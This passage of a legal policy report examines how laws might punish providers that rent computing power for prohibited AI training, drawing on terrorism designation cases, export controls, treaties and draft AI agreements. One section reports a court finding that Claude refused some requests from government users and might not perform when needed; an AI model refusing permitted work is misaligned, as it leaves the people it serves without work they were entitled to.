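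The same analysts expect Chinese companies to train their models in China and run the finished models abroad. The most sensitive work would then move away from foreign providers, but it wouldn't necessarily stop. The analysts also estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts are already in China. If that is right, a rule about foreign data centers would not cover a large supply of chips.

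Six months before the rule, Tan described the wider dispute. Supporters of cloud controls find it illogical to ban the sale of a chip but allow its rental. Critics reply that controls could push Southeast Asian data centers toward Chinese chips, provoke retaliation, and deprive American intelligence agencies of a view of what Chinese developers are doing. They also point out that 2,300 Blackwells are enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. That last argument is weaker against the Tencent deal, and many small rentals can add up. Tan suggested applying strict identity checks to companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, auditing customers above a compute threshold, and reviewing license applications only for clusters big enough for frontier training, a much higher threshold than the one BIS chose.

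### The Remote Access Security Act

The new rule targets foreign data centers. BIS has little power over chips that an American provider buys and keeps in the United States, because no export takes place. Tan warned that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American data centers instead.

The Remote Access Security Act would address this by changing the legal definition of an export to include remote access to computing power. BIS could then require licenses for the rental itself, wherever the chips were, and impose civil and criminal penalties on American and foreign providers. Tan expects any resulting controls to automatically cover Chinese companies on the Entity List and their majority-owned subsidiaries. That would be close to a designation-based offense for compute, except that BIS could license particular rentals.

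The House passed a version of the bill in 2024 as part of a larger package on China, but it stalled in the Senate. The House later passed a revised version with support from both parties. It had not become law by early December 2026, when Nanos and colleagues listed it among the legislation still "on the way." The bill would give BIS the authority to write rules, but would not itself prohibit any lease. BIS could hold that authority in reserve as a bargaining tool with China.

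## Who could put an AI developer on a list, and how could it object?

The remote-access rule covers customers based on where they are headquartered, so no official has to judge any particular company. A designation-based offense would require that judgment. If officials listed a developer that had done nothing wrong, providers that obeyed the list would cut it off, and a provider that kept serving it could face prison. The United States already lists terrorist groups and Chinese technology companies, and since 2001 its courts have gradually worked out what a listed party can demand.

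### How the State Department lists a terrorist group

Section 1189 of Title 8 of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary of State designate a foreign organization as a terrorist organization if it engages in terrorism, or has the capability and intent to, and its terrorism threatens American nationals or national security. The law defines national security to include the country's "economic interests." In 1999 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to review whether a group posed such a threat because it considered the matter a political judgment.

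The Secretary sends congressional leaders a classified notice seven days before designating a group. Once the notice is sent, the Treasury can order American banks to freeze the group's assets. The Secretary then publishes the designation in the Federal Register, and section 2339B applies from that day. Section 1189 does not require the Secretary to warn the group.

The group has 30 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to set the designation aside, for example because it is arbitrary, violates the Constitution or lacks substantial support. The court looks only at the government's file, including any classified evidence, which the group may never see. Meanwhile the designation stays in force.

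Until 2004 a designation lapsed after two years unless the Secretary renewed it. Now it lasts until someone revokes it. The group can petition for removal after two years, but it must supply evidence that circumstances have changed, and the Secretary has 180 days to decide. If five years pass without a review, the Secretary must conduct one, but no court can review the result. If the same rules applied to AI developers, two years without rented chips would probably put most of them out of business before they could petition.

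A supplier is in a worse position than the group. Only the group can challenge its designation in the D.C. Circuit, and a defendant charged with supporting it can't argue at trial that the designation was invalid. Under section 1189, a later revocation doesn't excuse earlier support either. In July 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio revoked the designation of the al-Nusrah Front, one of the groups that Lafarge paid, according to the Congressional Research Service. A company that had paid al-Nusrah before then could still face prosecution.

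### Fifteen years on the list

The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (PMOI), an exile group opposed to the Iranian government, was on the original 1997 list. Two years later the State Department added the National Council of Resistance of Iran, a political coalition, as another name for the PMOI. Their lawsuits produced most of the law on what a listed group can demand.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
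| October 1997 | The Secretary of State designates the PMOI |
| June 2001 | The D.C. Circuit rules that both groups should have had notice and a chance to reply |
| July 2008 | The PMOI petitions for removal |
| January 2009 | The Secretary refuses |
| July 2010 | The D.C. Circuit finds the refusal procedurally unfair |
| June 2012 | The D.C. Circuit gives the Secretary four months to decide |
| September 2012 | The Secretary removes the PMOI from the list |

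In 2001 the court held that the Secretary must tell a group about a planned designation, show it the unclassified evidence, and let it respond, at least in writing. The Secretary can postpone these steps only by showing a specific need. In 2010 the court found that the PMOI had been able to submit its own evidence but had not seen the unclassified material against it until the decision was final.

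The PMOI won both times but stayed on the list because the court was unwilling to remove it while the government corrected the procedure. After the 2010 ruling, the State Department went almost two years without reaching a decision. It acted only after the court threatened to take the group off the list. A compute law could avoid this by making a listing lapse if the agency missed its deadline.

The bar on challenging a designation at trial also came up in a PMOI case. Prosecutors in Los Angeles charged several people with raising money for the group between 1997 and 2001, when its designation rested on the procedure that the D.C. Circuit found unconstitutional. The trial judge dismissed the charges, but a federal appeals court reinstated them. It reasoned that the crime was giving money to a group on the list, whether or not the group belonged there. The court compared this to the law against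 felons having guns, which applies even if the felon's conviction was invalid, until a court overturns it.

That reasoning makes sense if the aim is for everyone to obey the list until a court changes it. But it is harsh on a compute provider, which can't contest the listing beforehand or raise its flaws afterward. A compute law could let providers join the developer's court challenge, or give them a defense if a court later finds that the developer never met the criteria.

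### Lists of Chinese technology companies

The Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" is a closer model for a list of AI developers, since it names large commercial firms with lawful products. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed the phone maker Xiaomi under a 1999 law. The listing would have barred Americans from investing in the company. The Pentagon's main evidence was that a Chinese ministry had given Xiaomi's founder an award and that the company planned to invest in 5G and AI. A federal judge blocked the listing in March because this evidence fell far short of showing that the Chinese military controlled Xiaomi or was affiliated with it. Two months later, the government agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list.

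Congress passed a new law for the list that same January and later widened the criteria. The list now covers companies that receive help from Chinese science programs with links to military planning. The drone maker DJI has been on it since 2022. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit explained in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) that the Pentagon needed only evidence that "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate." A single news article was enough to support one of the Pentagon's findings. It reported that a Chinese planning agency had recognized DJI as one of 1,636 national technology centers, and that such centers receive subsidies and tax breaks. DJI said it had never received help through the program, but the judges thought it reasonable to infer that it had.

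The listing criteria probably explain Xiaomi's success and DJI's difficulties better than the amount of evidence does. One news article can show that a company qualifies for subsidies, but it can hardly show that an army controls it. Courts would be similarly lenient about a compute list if the law let officials list any developer that "contributes to" dangerous AI. They would have much more to check if the law required officials to find that the developer had carried out a particular run without authorization.

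DJI won on one point. The Pentagon had redacted its entire explanation of how DJI contributes to China's defense industry, and the trial judge had relied instead on arguments from the government's lawyers. The appeals court said judges can't supply reasons that an agency hasn't given, and sent the case back for the judge to consider the classified version. But the court rejected DJI's complaint that the Pentagon had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which DJI said were in the same program. An agency need not investigate every similar company before listing one. A government could therefore list one AI developer and not its competitors, even if they were doing much the same thing.

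Four days later, Hesai, a maker of laser sensors for cars, won a clearer victory. The D.C. Circuit held in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) that the Pentagon had to show the company its unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it. The court applied the PMOI rulings directly. A company is entitled to this process if the listing both damages its reputation and takes away a legal right, in this case the right to compete for government contracts. DJI had lost the same right but didn't rely on that loss in its appeal. It argued instead that the listing had largely shut it out of its business, which was hard to believe because it had about 90% of the world's consumer drone market.

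The *Hesai* opinion relies on a 1971 Supreme Court case in which a Wisconsin police chief had posted a notice in the town's liquor stores forbidding them to sell to a particular woman. The Court held that she should first have been notified and given a hearing. Under a designation-based compute offense, a list would likewise name a customer and forbid sales to it, so a developer with constitutional rights would almost certainly be entitled to a hearing. A foreign developer with no presence in the United States might not be.

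Even so, Hesai stayed on the list while the Pentagon reconsidered, and by then the Pentagon had already named it on a new list. That list, published in June 2026, added more than twenty parent companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026). The main legal consequence is exclusion from government contracts and funding, but private customers may leave too. DJI said two major clients stopped buying from it. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a case about a Chinese pharmaceutical company, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia compared the list to a scarlet letter. If a list can drive away customers who are still allowed to buy, one backed by prison sentences would probably drive away suppliers that the law doesn't cover.

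### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government took similar action against an American AI developer. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted Anthropic's Claude models to be available for "all lawful uses." Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk.

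Hegseth also ordered companies that do business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, the order would have covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent chips to Anthropic and also sell cloud services to the military. So for a short time, an American developer faced something like a ban on its supply of computing power. The government later conceded that no statute authorized this part of the order.

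Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Judge Rita Lin called the government's record "slim." The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. According to the memo, Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, but the government offered no evidence of this and did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that it had no such access. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and should have given the company a chance to respond first.

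A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's action under the other law, two to one. The court found "ample support" for the view that Claude might not perform when needed, since Anthropic trains it to refuse some tasks and it had refused requests from government users. The majority saw no retaliation, because the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and not on the company's political views. It also considered the notice adequate, although Anthropic could respond only after the exclusion. The law allows a later response if national security is urgently at stake.

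The rulings concern different statutes, so both can stand. But the judges took different views of similar facts, and a company deciding whether to challenge a listing could not easily have predicted the results. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticizes the ruling for leaving contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case, but its concern is reasonable because many suppliers restrict how customers use their products.

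The D.C. Circuit's ruling is weak support for a compute list. It concerns the government's choice of its own suppliers, where officials have always had a lot of freedom. When the court refused to suspend the exclusion in April, it weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the military's needs during a war. A compute list would interfere with contracts between private companies, and losing all its rented chips would threaten a developer's existence. Officials would need clear authority from Congress for such a list, and courts would probably examine their reasons more closely.

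A list that includes American developers would also be easy to abuse. Developers argue in public about how the government should regulate AI, and officials could list one because of what it said. Lin's ruling shows that courts can catch this, at least when officials state their motives on social media, but more careful officials would leave less evidence. Drafters could reduce the risk by requiring a finding about a specific training run, since a developer's opinions don't affect whether it had authorization. Congress could not easily avoid the problem by naming the developer in the law itself, because the Constitution forbids laws that single someone out for punishment without trial.

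The government has less need to list an American developer than a terrorist group. Lists of terrorist groups are useful partly because the government cannot reach the groups directly. It can search an American developer's offices, take the developer to court and order it to stop a run.

### Subsidiaries, new names and shell companies

A listed developer could move its staff and models to a new company within days. Section 1189 lets the Secretary of State amend a designation if a group changes its name, merges, or dissolves and re-forms under another name, but the amendment takes effect only when the Secretary publishes it in the Federal Register. The al-Nusrah Front became part of Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham in January 2017, and the State Department did not add that name to the designation until May 2018. A developer could finish a prohibited run long before such an amendment took effect.

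The PMOI litigation produced a test based on control. In 2004 the D.C. Circuit held that the government could treat the National Council as the PMOI because the PMOI so dominated the council that the two were not meaningfully independent. The test is flexible, but applying it requires evidence about who gives the orders, which a compute provider seldom has.

The Commerce Department tried a simpler test in September 2025. Its affiliates rule automatically extended export restrictions on certain listed companies to any foreign company in which they owned 50% or more. Stakes held by different listed companies counted together, so a cloud startup owned 30% by one and 20% by another was covered even if neither controlled it. An exporter that knew a foreign company had a listed owner but couldn't determine the owner's share generally needed a license.

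The Commerce Department suspended the rule under the truce with China after only about six weeks in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension by two months, to January 10, 2027, so exporters will soon face the same uncertainty again. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the extension as trade diplomacy, which has little to do with what the listed companies are doing.

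The table applies the three tests to customers that a listed AI developer might use to rent GPUs.

| Customer | At least 50% ownership | Control | Amendment for a re-formed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary, 60% owned | Covered | Covered if the developer dominates it | Not covered |
| Joint venture, 49% owned but run by the developer | Not covered | Probably covered | Not covered |
| New company with the same investors and staff, after the developer dissolves | Not covered | Doubtful, since the old company is gone | Covered once published |
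| Shell company that an employee owns on the developer's behalf | Not covered on paper | Covered if someone can prove the arrangement | Covered once published as an alias |
| Independent startup founded by former employees | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The ownership test is the easiest for providers to apply, but it misses a new company with the same investors, and forming one is probably the most obvious way around a list. An AI law could also treat any company that continues training a listed developer's model as listed, a test that terrorism law has no use for. A developer that moves to a new company will usually want to take its partly trained model along, because starting again would waste months of computing. Providers can't normally see which model a customer is training, so this test would work better as a ground for officials to amend the list than as something providers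 had to check.

Giving notice before a listing makes evasion easier. In *Hesai*, the government argued that a company with advance warning might spin off assets or hide its ownership. The court was not persuaded, because the government hadn't explained why a publicly traded company that was already on the list would do this. The argument would be stronger against a private AI developer that was secretly training a model, because the developer could copy the model abroad or hurry to finish training. Courts have accepted a similar reason for freezing a suspected terrorist group's money without warning. A compute law could allow a short emergency listing, perhaps for 30 days, and require a hearing before officials could extend it.

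### An international body, a national government or a court?

An international body could make one list for every member country, so a developer refused by an American provider couldn't simply rent computing power in Malaysia. Companies and governments might also trust such a list more than one made by a commercial rival's government. But countries would be reluctant to let the body list their own leading developers, and intelligence agencies might not share the evidence. An international list would also raise a legal problem in the United States, because a provider could go to prison over a list that no American court had reviewed. Congress could require an American agency to hold a hearing before adopting each international listing, but the agency would sometimes refuse, and the two lists would then differ.

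National governments can act faster, and their own courts can review what they do, but their lists can differ. A British tribunal ordered the government to lift its ban on the PMOI in 2007, and the European Union removed the group in January 2009, but the United States kept it on its list until September 2012. A company operating on both sides of the Atlantic had to follow the American ban for more than three years after the European one ended. The same would happen with compute, since most large providers do business in the United States and would follow its list everywhere.

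Alternatively, officials could bring their evidence to a judge, who would decide whether to list the developer. This would protect developers best, because the judge would weigh the evidence afresh. In the existing system, judges ask only whether officials had an adequate basis for their decision. Speed needn't be a serious problem, since judges can issue temporary orders within hours. The harder problems are secret evidence and expertise. A judge may have to decide whether a run exceeded a computing limit from technical records that the developer isn't allowed to see.

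Under existing court rules, an injunction could work much like listing a single developer. If a law banned certain training runs and let the government seek injunctions, a judge could order a developer to stop such a run. Under the federal rules of procedure, the injunction would also bind anyone who knew about it and acted in concert with the developer, so a provider that kept supplying chips for the run could be in contempt of court. For an American developer, this is probably better than a list, because the judge hears the developer before issuing a lasting order and can let it keep its chatbot running. An injunction is much less useful against a foreign developer that ignores American courts, so a government list has a clearer purpose in that case.

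## How do treaties and other statutes combine the two structures?

An international agreement banning certain training runs could not by itself make an American provider criminally liable. Federal crimes come from statutes, so Congress would have to pass one, and other member countries would need their own. Several treaties and UN Security Council resolutions already require countries to punish or prohibit support for terrorism and weapons programs, but they differ a good deal in what a supplier must know.

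### The terrorist-financing convention

Article 2 of the United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* (1999) is conduct-based. A person commits the offense by "unlawfully and wilfully" providing or collecting funds with the intention that someone use them for a terrorist act, or "in the knowledge that they are to be used" for one. As under section 2339A, knowledge is enough, and a person can be guilty even if nobody spends the money on an attack. Article 4 requires each member country to make this a crime.

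The convention defines its predicate crimes in two ways. An annex lists other treaties whose offenses count automatically, and Article 2 adds a general definition that covers any act intended to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or compel a government. An AI agreement could likewise put the supplier offense in its main text and the technical definition of prohibited training in an annex, where it would be easier to update. But the convention lets a country exclude any annexed treaty it hasn't joined. If an AI agreement allowed similar exclusions, providers could move to the country with the narrowest definition.

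Three other provisions matter for an industry made up of companies that operate across borders:

- A company must be liable when one of its managers commits the offense in that role, but the liability can be criminal, civil or administrative.
- A country that finds a suspect on its territory must either extradite them or submit the case to its own prosecutors.
- Most of the convention doesn't apply when the offense, the suspect and the suspect's nationality all belong to one country and no other country has a claim to jurisdiction.

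The last rule would leave a large gap in an AI agreement, since an American provider often leases chips in the United States to an American developer. Terrorism treaties can leave domestic cases to national law because nearly every country already punishes attacks in its own territory, but no similar national laws exist for AI training.

The convention would probably not cover compute leases, even though it defines "funds" broadly, as "assets of every kind, whether tangible or intangible." According to *Terrorist Financing Convention*, an encyclopedia article, the International Court of Justice held in a case brought by Ukraine that the convention covers the movement of funds and not the supply of weapons. A provider supplies GPU-hours for direct use in training, much as an arms dealer supplies rifles for direct use in an attack. An AI agreement would therefore have to mention computing power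 explicitly.

### Section 2339C

Congress implemented the convention in 2002 through 18 U.S.C. 2339C (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Terrorism*, 2017). The statute's main offense closely follows Article 2, including its requirement of either intention or knowledge, and carries up to 20 years in prison.

The section overlaps heavily with section 2339A, which already covered money. But it adds the convention's general category of terrorist acts, so prosecutors don't always have to match the defendant's conduct to a listed crime. It also covers *collecting* funds. A compute law with a similar provision could apply to a broker that reserved GPU capacity for a prohibited run but had not yet supplied any.

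A separate part of section 2339C makes it a crime to conceal the source, ownership or control of support, knowing that it is going to a designated terrorist group in violation of section 2339B. Section 2339C therefore combines a financing offense based on conduct with a concealment offense that can depend on a designation. The concealment offense would work well for computing power. A reseller that invented a customer to hide a listed developer would be easier to convict of concealment than a provider that had failed to discover who its customer was.

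### Three Security Council resolutions

Treaties bind only the countries that join them, but the Security Council can impose duties on every UN member. It did so in *Resolution 1267* (1999), on the Taliban; *Resolution 1373* (2001), after the September 11 attacks; and *Resolution 1540* (2004), on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

| Provision | What countries must do | Mental element for the supplier |
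|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1267, paragraph 4(b) | Keep funds from going "to or for the benefit of the Taliban" | None stated |
| Resolution 1373, paragraph 1(b) | Criminalize "wilful" funding of terrorist acts | Intention or knowledge that the funds will serve such acts |
| Resolution 1373, paragraph 1(d) | Prohibit resources and services "for the benefit of persons who commit" terrorist acts | None stated |
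| Resolution 1540, paragraph 2 | Pass laws against attempts to "assist or finance" non-state actors' weapons programs | None stated |

Resolution 1267 applies sanctions to targets on a list. To press the Taliban to hand over Osama bin Laden, the Security Council created a committee to designate the funds and aircraft that the sanctions would cover. Later resolutions extended the sanctions to named people and groups, including al-Qaeda. The resolution calls on countries to "impose appropriate penalties" on violators but lets them decide what a violator must have known. Under an AI agreement with the same wording, one country might imprison only providers that knew their customer was listed, while another might fine any provider that supplied a listed customer, even unknowingly.

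Two details of the Taliban sanctions would suit a compute list. The sanctions took effect 30 days after the vote, which gave suppliers time to wind down, and they applied despite any existing contract. They were also due to end once the Taliban complied. A compute listing that ended when a developer stopped its run and opened its records would give the developer a reason to cooperate.

Resolution 1373 combines the two structures. Paragraph 1(b) took the main offense from the 1999 convention, which had not yet come into force, and made it binding on every country. Paragraph 1(d) bans support based on who receives it, whatever the support is for. It also covers companies that terrorists own or control. It doesn't list the recipients, so each country must identify them itself. The resolution requires countries to "criminalize" the conduct in 1(b) but only to "prohibit" the conduct in 1(d). A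 country could therefore punish knowing support for an attack with prison and enforce the ban on dealing with terrorists through fines or licensing.

That difference shrank in 2019. Resolution 2462 requires countries to be able to prosecute, as serious crimes, the provision of funds, resources and services intended to benefit terrorist organizations or individual terrorists, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution* (2019). The ban in paragraph 1(d) applies to support "for any purpose," even without "a link to a specific terrorist act," according to a passage quoted by the Charity & Security Network. Over 20 years, the international standard moved most of the way from the structure of section 2339A to that of section 2339B.

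Aid groups objected to the change for the same reasons they object to the American law. In a statement published by the human rights federation FIDH, Letta Tayler of Human Rights Watch warned that criminalizing food and medicine for civilians in areas held by armed extremists "could have disastrous effects." A compute offense that people accept because it is narrow could be broadened in the same way. Once countries have agreed to punish suppliers who know about a prohibited run, officials who find knowledge hard to prove may well ask for a broader offense.

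Resolution 1540 is closer to computing because it concerns the development of a dangerous technology, whether or not anyone has planned an attack. It also requires export controls, including "end-user controls," with criminal or civil penalties. It covers any "non-State actor," defined as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State," and has no list of recipients. Copying that definition in an AI agreement would be a mistake because a company that carried out a prohibited run with its own government's approval would arguably fall outside it. Governments worried about a race to build advanced AI would be at least as concerned about those runs as about secret private ones.

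### Support for a weapons program

A US law passed in 2004, 18 U.S.C. 832, defines a crime by both the type of program supported and the type of recipient. According to Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), it punishes anyone who "knowingly provides material support or resources" to a nuclear or other weapons-of-mass-destruction program of a "foreign terrorist power." The maximum sentence is 20 years. FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 832* defines a foreign terrorist power as either a designated terrorist organization or a country the United States has designated a state sponsor of terrorism.

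The supplier doesn't have to know of a planned attack or want the program to succeed. Unlike section 2339B, the section doesn't state what the supplier must know about the recipient. Courts would probably require the supplier to know at least that the support was going to a weapons program and whose program it was.

Section 832 uses section 2339A's definition of material support, which includes any service. A provider that knowingly rented GPUs to Iran's government for designing nuclear warheads would therefore already be committing a crime. If the provider instead rented GPUs to an Iranian hospital, it might violate sanctions but not section 832, even if the lease freed other chips for the warheads. Congress wrote section 832 eight years after adopting the fungibility argument for section 2339B, but still limited the offense to support for the weapons program itself.

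One prosecution shows how much the word "program" can cover. In June 2025 a federal jury in Virginia convicted Muhammad Pahlawan of several crimes, including supporting the weapons-of-mass-destruction program of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Pahlawan had captained a boat carrying Iranian missile parts toward Yemen. Section 832 borrows its definition of weapons of mass destruction from another statute, and that definition includes ordinary bombs and missiles, which most people would not call by that name. The case is weak evidence of how section 832 would apply to commercial suppliers, because Pahlawan was a smuggler.

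A compute version of section 832 would punish a provider for knowingly supporting the prohibited training program of a listed developer. It would cover fewer leases than either a conduct-based or a designation-based offense, because the prosecutor would have to prove both that the program was prohibited and that the developer was listed. Resolution 1373 has the opposite effect, since a supplier can violate it in either of two ways. Drafters who want to combine the two structures would need to specify whether the offense requires both elements or only one.

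### Draft AI agreements

The most detailed proposal that could provide a predicate crime for computing is a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the draft as an example of such an agreement. No government has adopted it.

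Its rules on training depend on the total number of operations:

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Over 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Over 10²³, to modify an existing model | Prohibited |

These limits are so low that the developer's ordinary-looking lease would be more than enough for a prohibited run. At 15% to 35% of peak speed, the 2,000 H100s in the running example would pass 10²² operations in four to nine hours and 10²⁴ in 17 to 39 days. Reaching 10²⁴ would cost roughly $2 million to $5 million in rent at the H100 transaction price.

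The draft does not make prohibited training a crime. Article IV obliges governments to ban runs above the limits and "not to permit" anyone in their jurisdiction to conduct them, but it specifies no penalty or mental element. Article IX requires each country to pass laws penalizing people and organizations, but only for restricted *research*, such as work on more efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues comment that these penalties may have to be severe. A country could comply with the draft by fining a company for a prohibited run, which would not create the predicate crime that a law modeled on section 2339A needs.

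Article VIII forbids assisting prohibited research by "hosting" it or "providing controlled tools or chips." The commentary gives the example of a company in one country whose employee, in a second country, remotely operates chips in a third. The article is close to a rule on compute rental, but it too binds governments rather than providers, and it doesn't mention knowledge. It also applies to research, so it is unclear whether it covers a lease for a large run that uses only familiar methods.

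The draft may treat suppliers lightly partly because it relies on inspectors. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, a threshold less than one fortieth of the one in the November 2026 export rule. Foreign inspectors would check what the chips of a provider with 2,000 GPUs were doing, so the provider would have little opportunity to help with a secret run. A supplier offense would matter mostly for owners of hidden clusters and for providers in countries outside the agreement. The draft handles those countries with a status rule, under which members would normally refuse to sell them any AI chips. Those countries could still rent monitored chips in member countries, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban this too.

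### Turning a treaty limit into a crime

Congress could fill the gap by making it a crime to conduct a run above the treaty limit without authorization. The definition of the crime would have to include the lack of authorization, because the draft allows exceptions above 10²⁴ operations for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The lower limit for modifying existing models would be harder to apply, because a provider may know how many operations a customer has used but not whether the customer started from scratch or from a model someone else had released.

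Congress could not safely copy the presumption in Article II of the draft that unauthorized development above the limits "shall be assumed" to aim at artificial superintelligence. Between governments, that rule avoids arguments about motive. But in an American criminal trial, the prosecutor must prove every element of the crime, and the Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a judge may not tell jurors to presume intent. The simplest solution is to leave the aim out of the crime, so that the prosecutor has to prove only that the defendant knowingly exceeded the limit without authorization.

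In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could also lower the limits immediately, so a lease could become support for a crime overnight. The lower limits would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved them. US drug law has a similar procedure. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that let the Attorney General temporarily ban new substances, with criminal penalties for making them. But the Attorney General is an American official acting under limits set by Congress. Courts might object if a foreign official could change an American crime, so Congress would probably need an American agency to adopt and publish each new limit before anyone could be prosecuted for violating it.

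Chemical weapons law shows how this kind of implementation can go wrong. As Scher and colleagues note, Congress passed a statute in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The statute made it a crime to use a chemical weapon or assist anyone who did, and it defined "chemical weapon" very broadly. Prosecutors later used it against a woman who had spread irritating chemicals on the door and mailbox of her husband's lover. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court threw out her conviction because Congress had not clearly meant the statute to cover a local assault. A compute statute that repeated a treaty's broad language could cause similar trouble if prosecutors used it against a university that had miscounted its operations.

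Other proposals set different limits. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, the draft has member countries meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. A yearly review is slow for a fast-moving technology, but it would give providers much more notice than an emergency change. The review reports that Trager and others suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ operations, while the campaign group PauseAI proposes 10²⁵. The 2,000 H100s would need roughly six months to a year to reach the higher figure. According to the review, proposals also disagree about whether to count only the initial training or to include later improvement and use of the model. Until drafters settle that,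 a provider could not know which of its customers' GPU-hours counted toward a crime.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could also create a predicate crime without a treaty, but two pending bills would not do so. The Remote Access Security Act would regulate suppliers directly by licensing chip rentals, but it would not prohibit any kind of training or set a limit on operations.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a federal testing program, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. Its duties fall on developers, and it would forbid them to deploy a model without complying. A company could therefore finish a training run of any size without breaking that rule, and the provider that rented it the chips would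 not have supported a violation.

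## Which structure suits which kind of compute supply?

Another bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw the development of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. People who violate or circumvent the ban or the pause would face up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as under section 2339B. Either prohibition could serve as the predicate crime for a compute offense, but the sponsors' summary mentions neither compute providers nor a list of developers. A provider's liability would probably depend on general accomplice law, or on whether renting out chips counts as circumventing the pause.

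British campaigners have come closer to proposing a supplier offense. ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, wrote the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament. The bill would punish anyone who intentionally engages in activities "designed to develop, or facilitate the development of" superintelligence, or who recklessly disregards the risk of doing so. It would also have the government monitor suppliers of computing power. It probably won't pass. Bills from individual members rarely do, as Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out. More than 70 MPs and peers support it, but the government considers it the wrong approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

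Neither bill borrows from the material-support laws, and no published proposal appears to apply those laws to computing power. This report therefore had to draft the three model offenses below and make its own comparison of them. The numbers in the offenses are only illustrations.

### Three model offenses

Suppose the law prohibits training above 10²⁴ operations without authorization, the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. At 15% to 35% of peak speed, a run of that size takes between 0.8 million and 1.9 million GPU-hours on H100s. Congress could then choose among these offenses:

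- Conduct-based offense: supplying computing power while knowing that someone will use it for prohibited training.
- Designation-based offense: supplying more than 100,000 GPU-hours in any 90 days to a listed developer, while knowing that the developer is on the list.
- Combined offense: supplying computing power to the prohibited training program of a listed developer, while knowing both that the training is prohibited and that the developer is listed.

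The threshold in the designation-based offense equals about 46 H100s running continuously, or $274,000 in rent at the H100 transaction price. This is one-eighth of the minimum compute for a prohibited run, so one provider couldn't supply a whole run without crossing it. Section 2339B has no such threshold, and it doesn't always require knowledge of the listing itself, whereas the model offense does.

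The combined offense resembles section 832, the ban on supporting the weapons programs of foreign terrorist powers. Anyone guilty of it is also guilty of the conduct-based offense, since both require knowledge of prohibited training. Congress would therefore have reason to pass it only as a substitute for the conduct-based offense, or as an aggravated version with a longer sentence. (This assumes that a "program" consists only of training. If it includes experiments and data preparation, the combined offense also covers some leases that the conduct-based one doesn't.)

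### Six cases

In the table, suppliers know that a developer is listed whenever it rents under its own name.

| Case | Conduct-based | Designation-based | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unlisted start-up rents 2,000 GPUs and tells the provider about its prohibited run | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| A listed developer rents 2,000 GPUs only for its chatbot | Not guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
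| A shell company rents 2,000 GPUs for a listed developer's prohibited run | Guilty if the provider knows about the run | Guilty if the provider knows who is behind the shell | Guilty if the provider knows both |
| A reseller rents 2,000 GPUs and passes them to a listed developer for a prohibited run | Provider and reseller each guilty if they know about the run | Reseller guilty; provider guilty if it knows who the final customer is | Each guilty if they know both |
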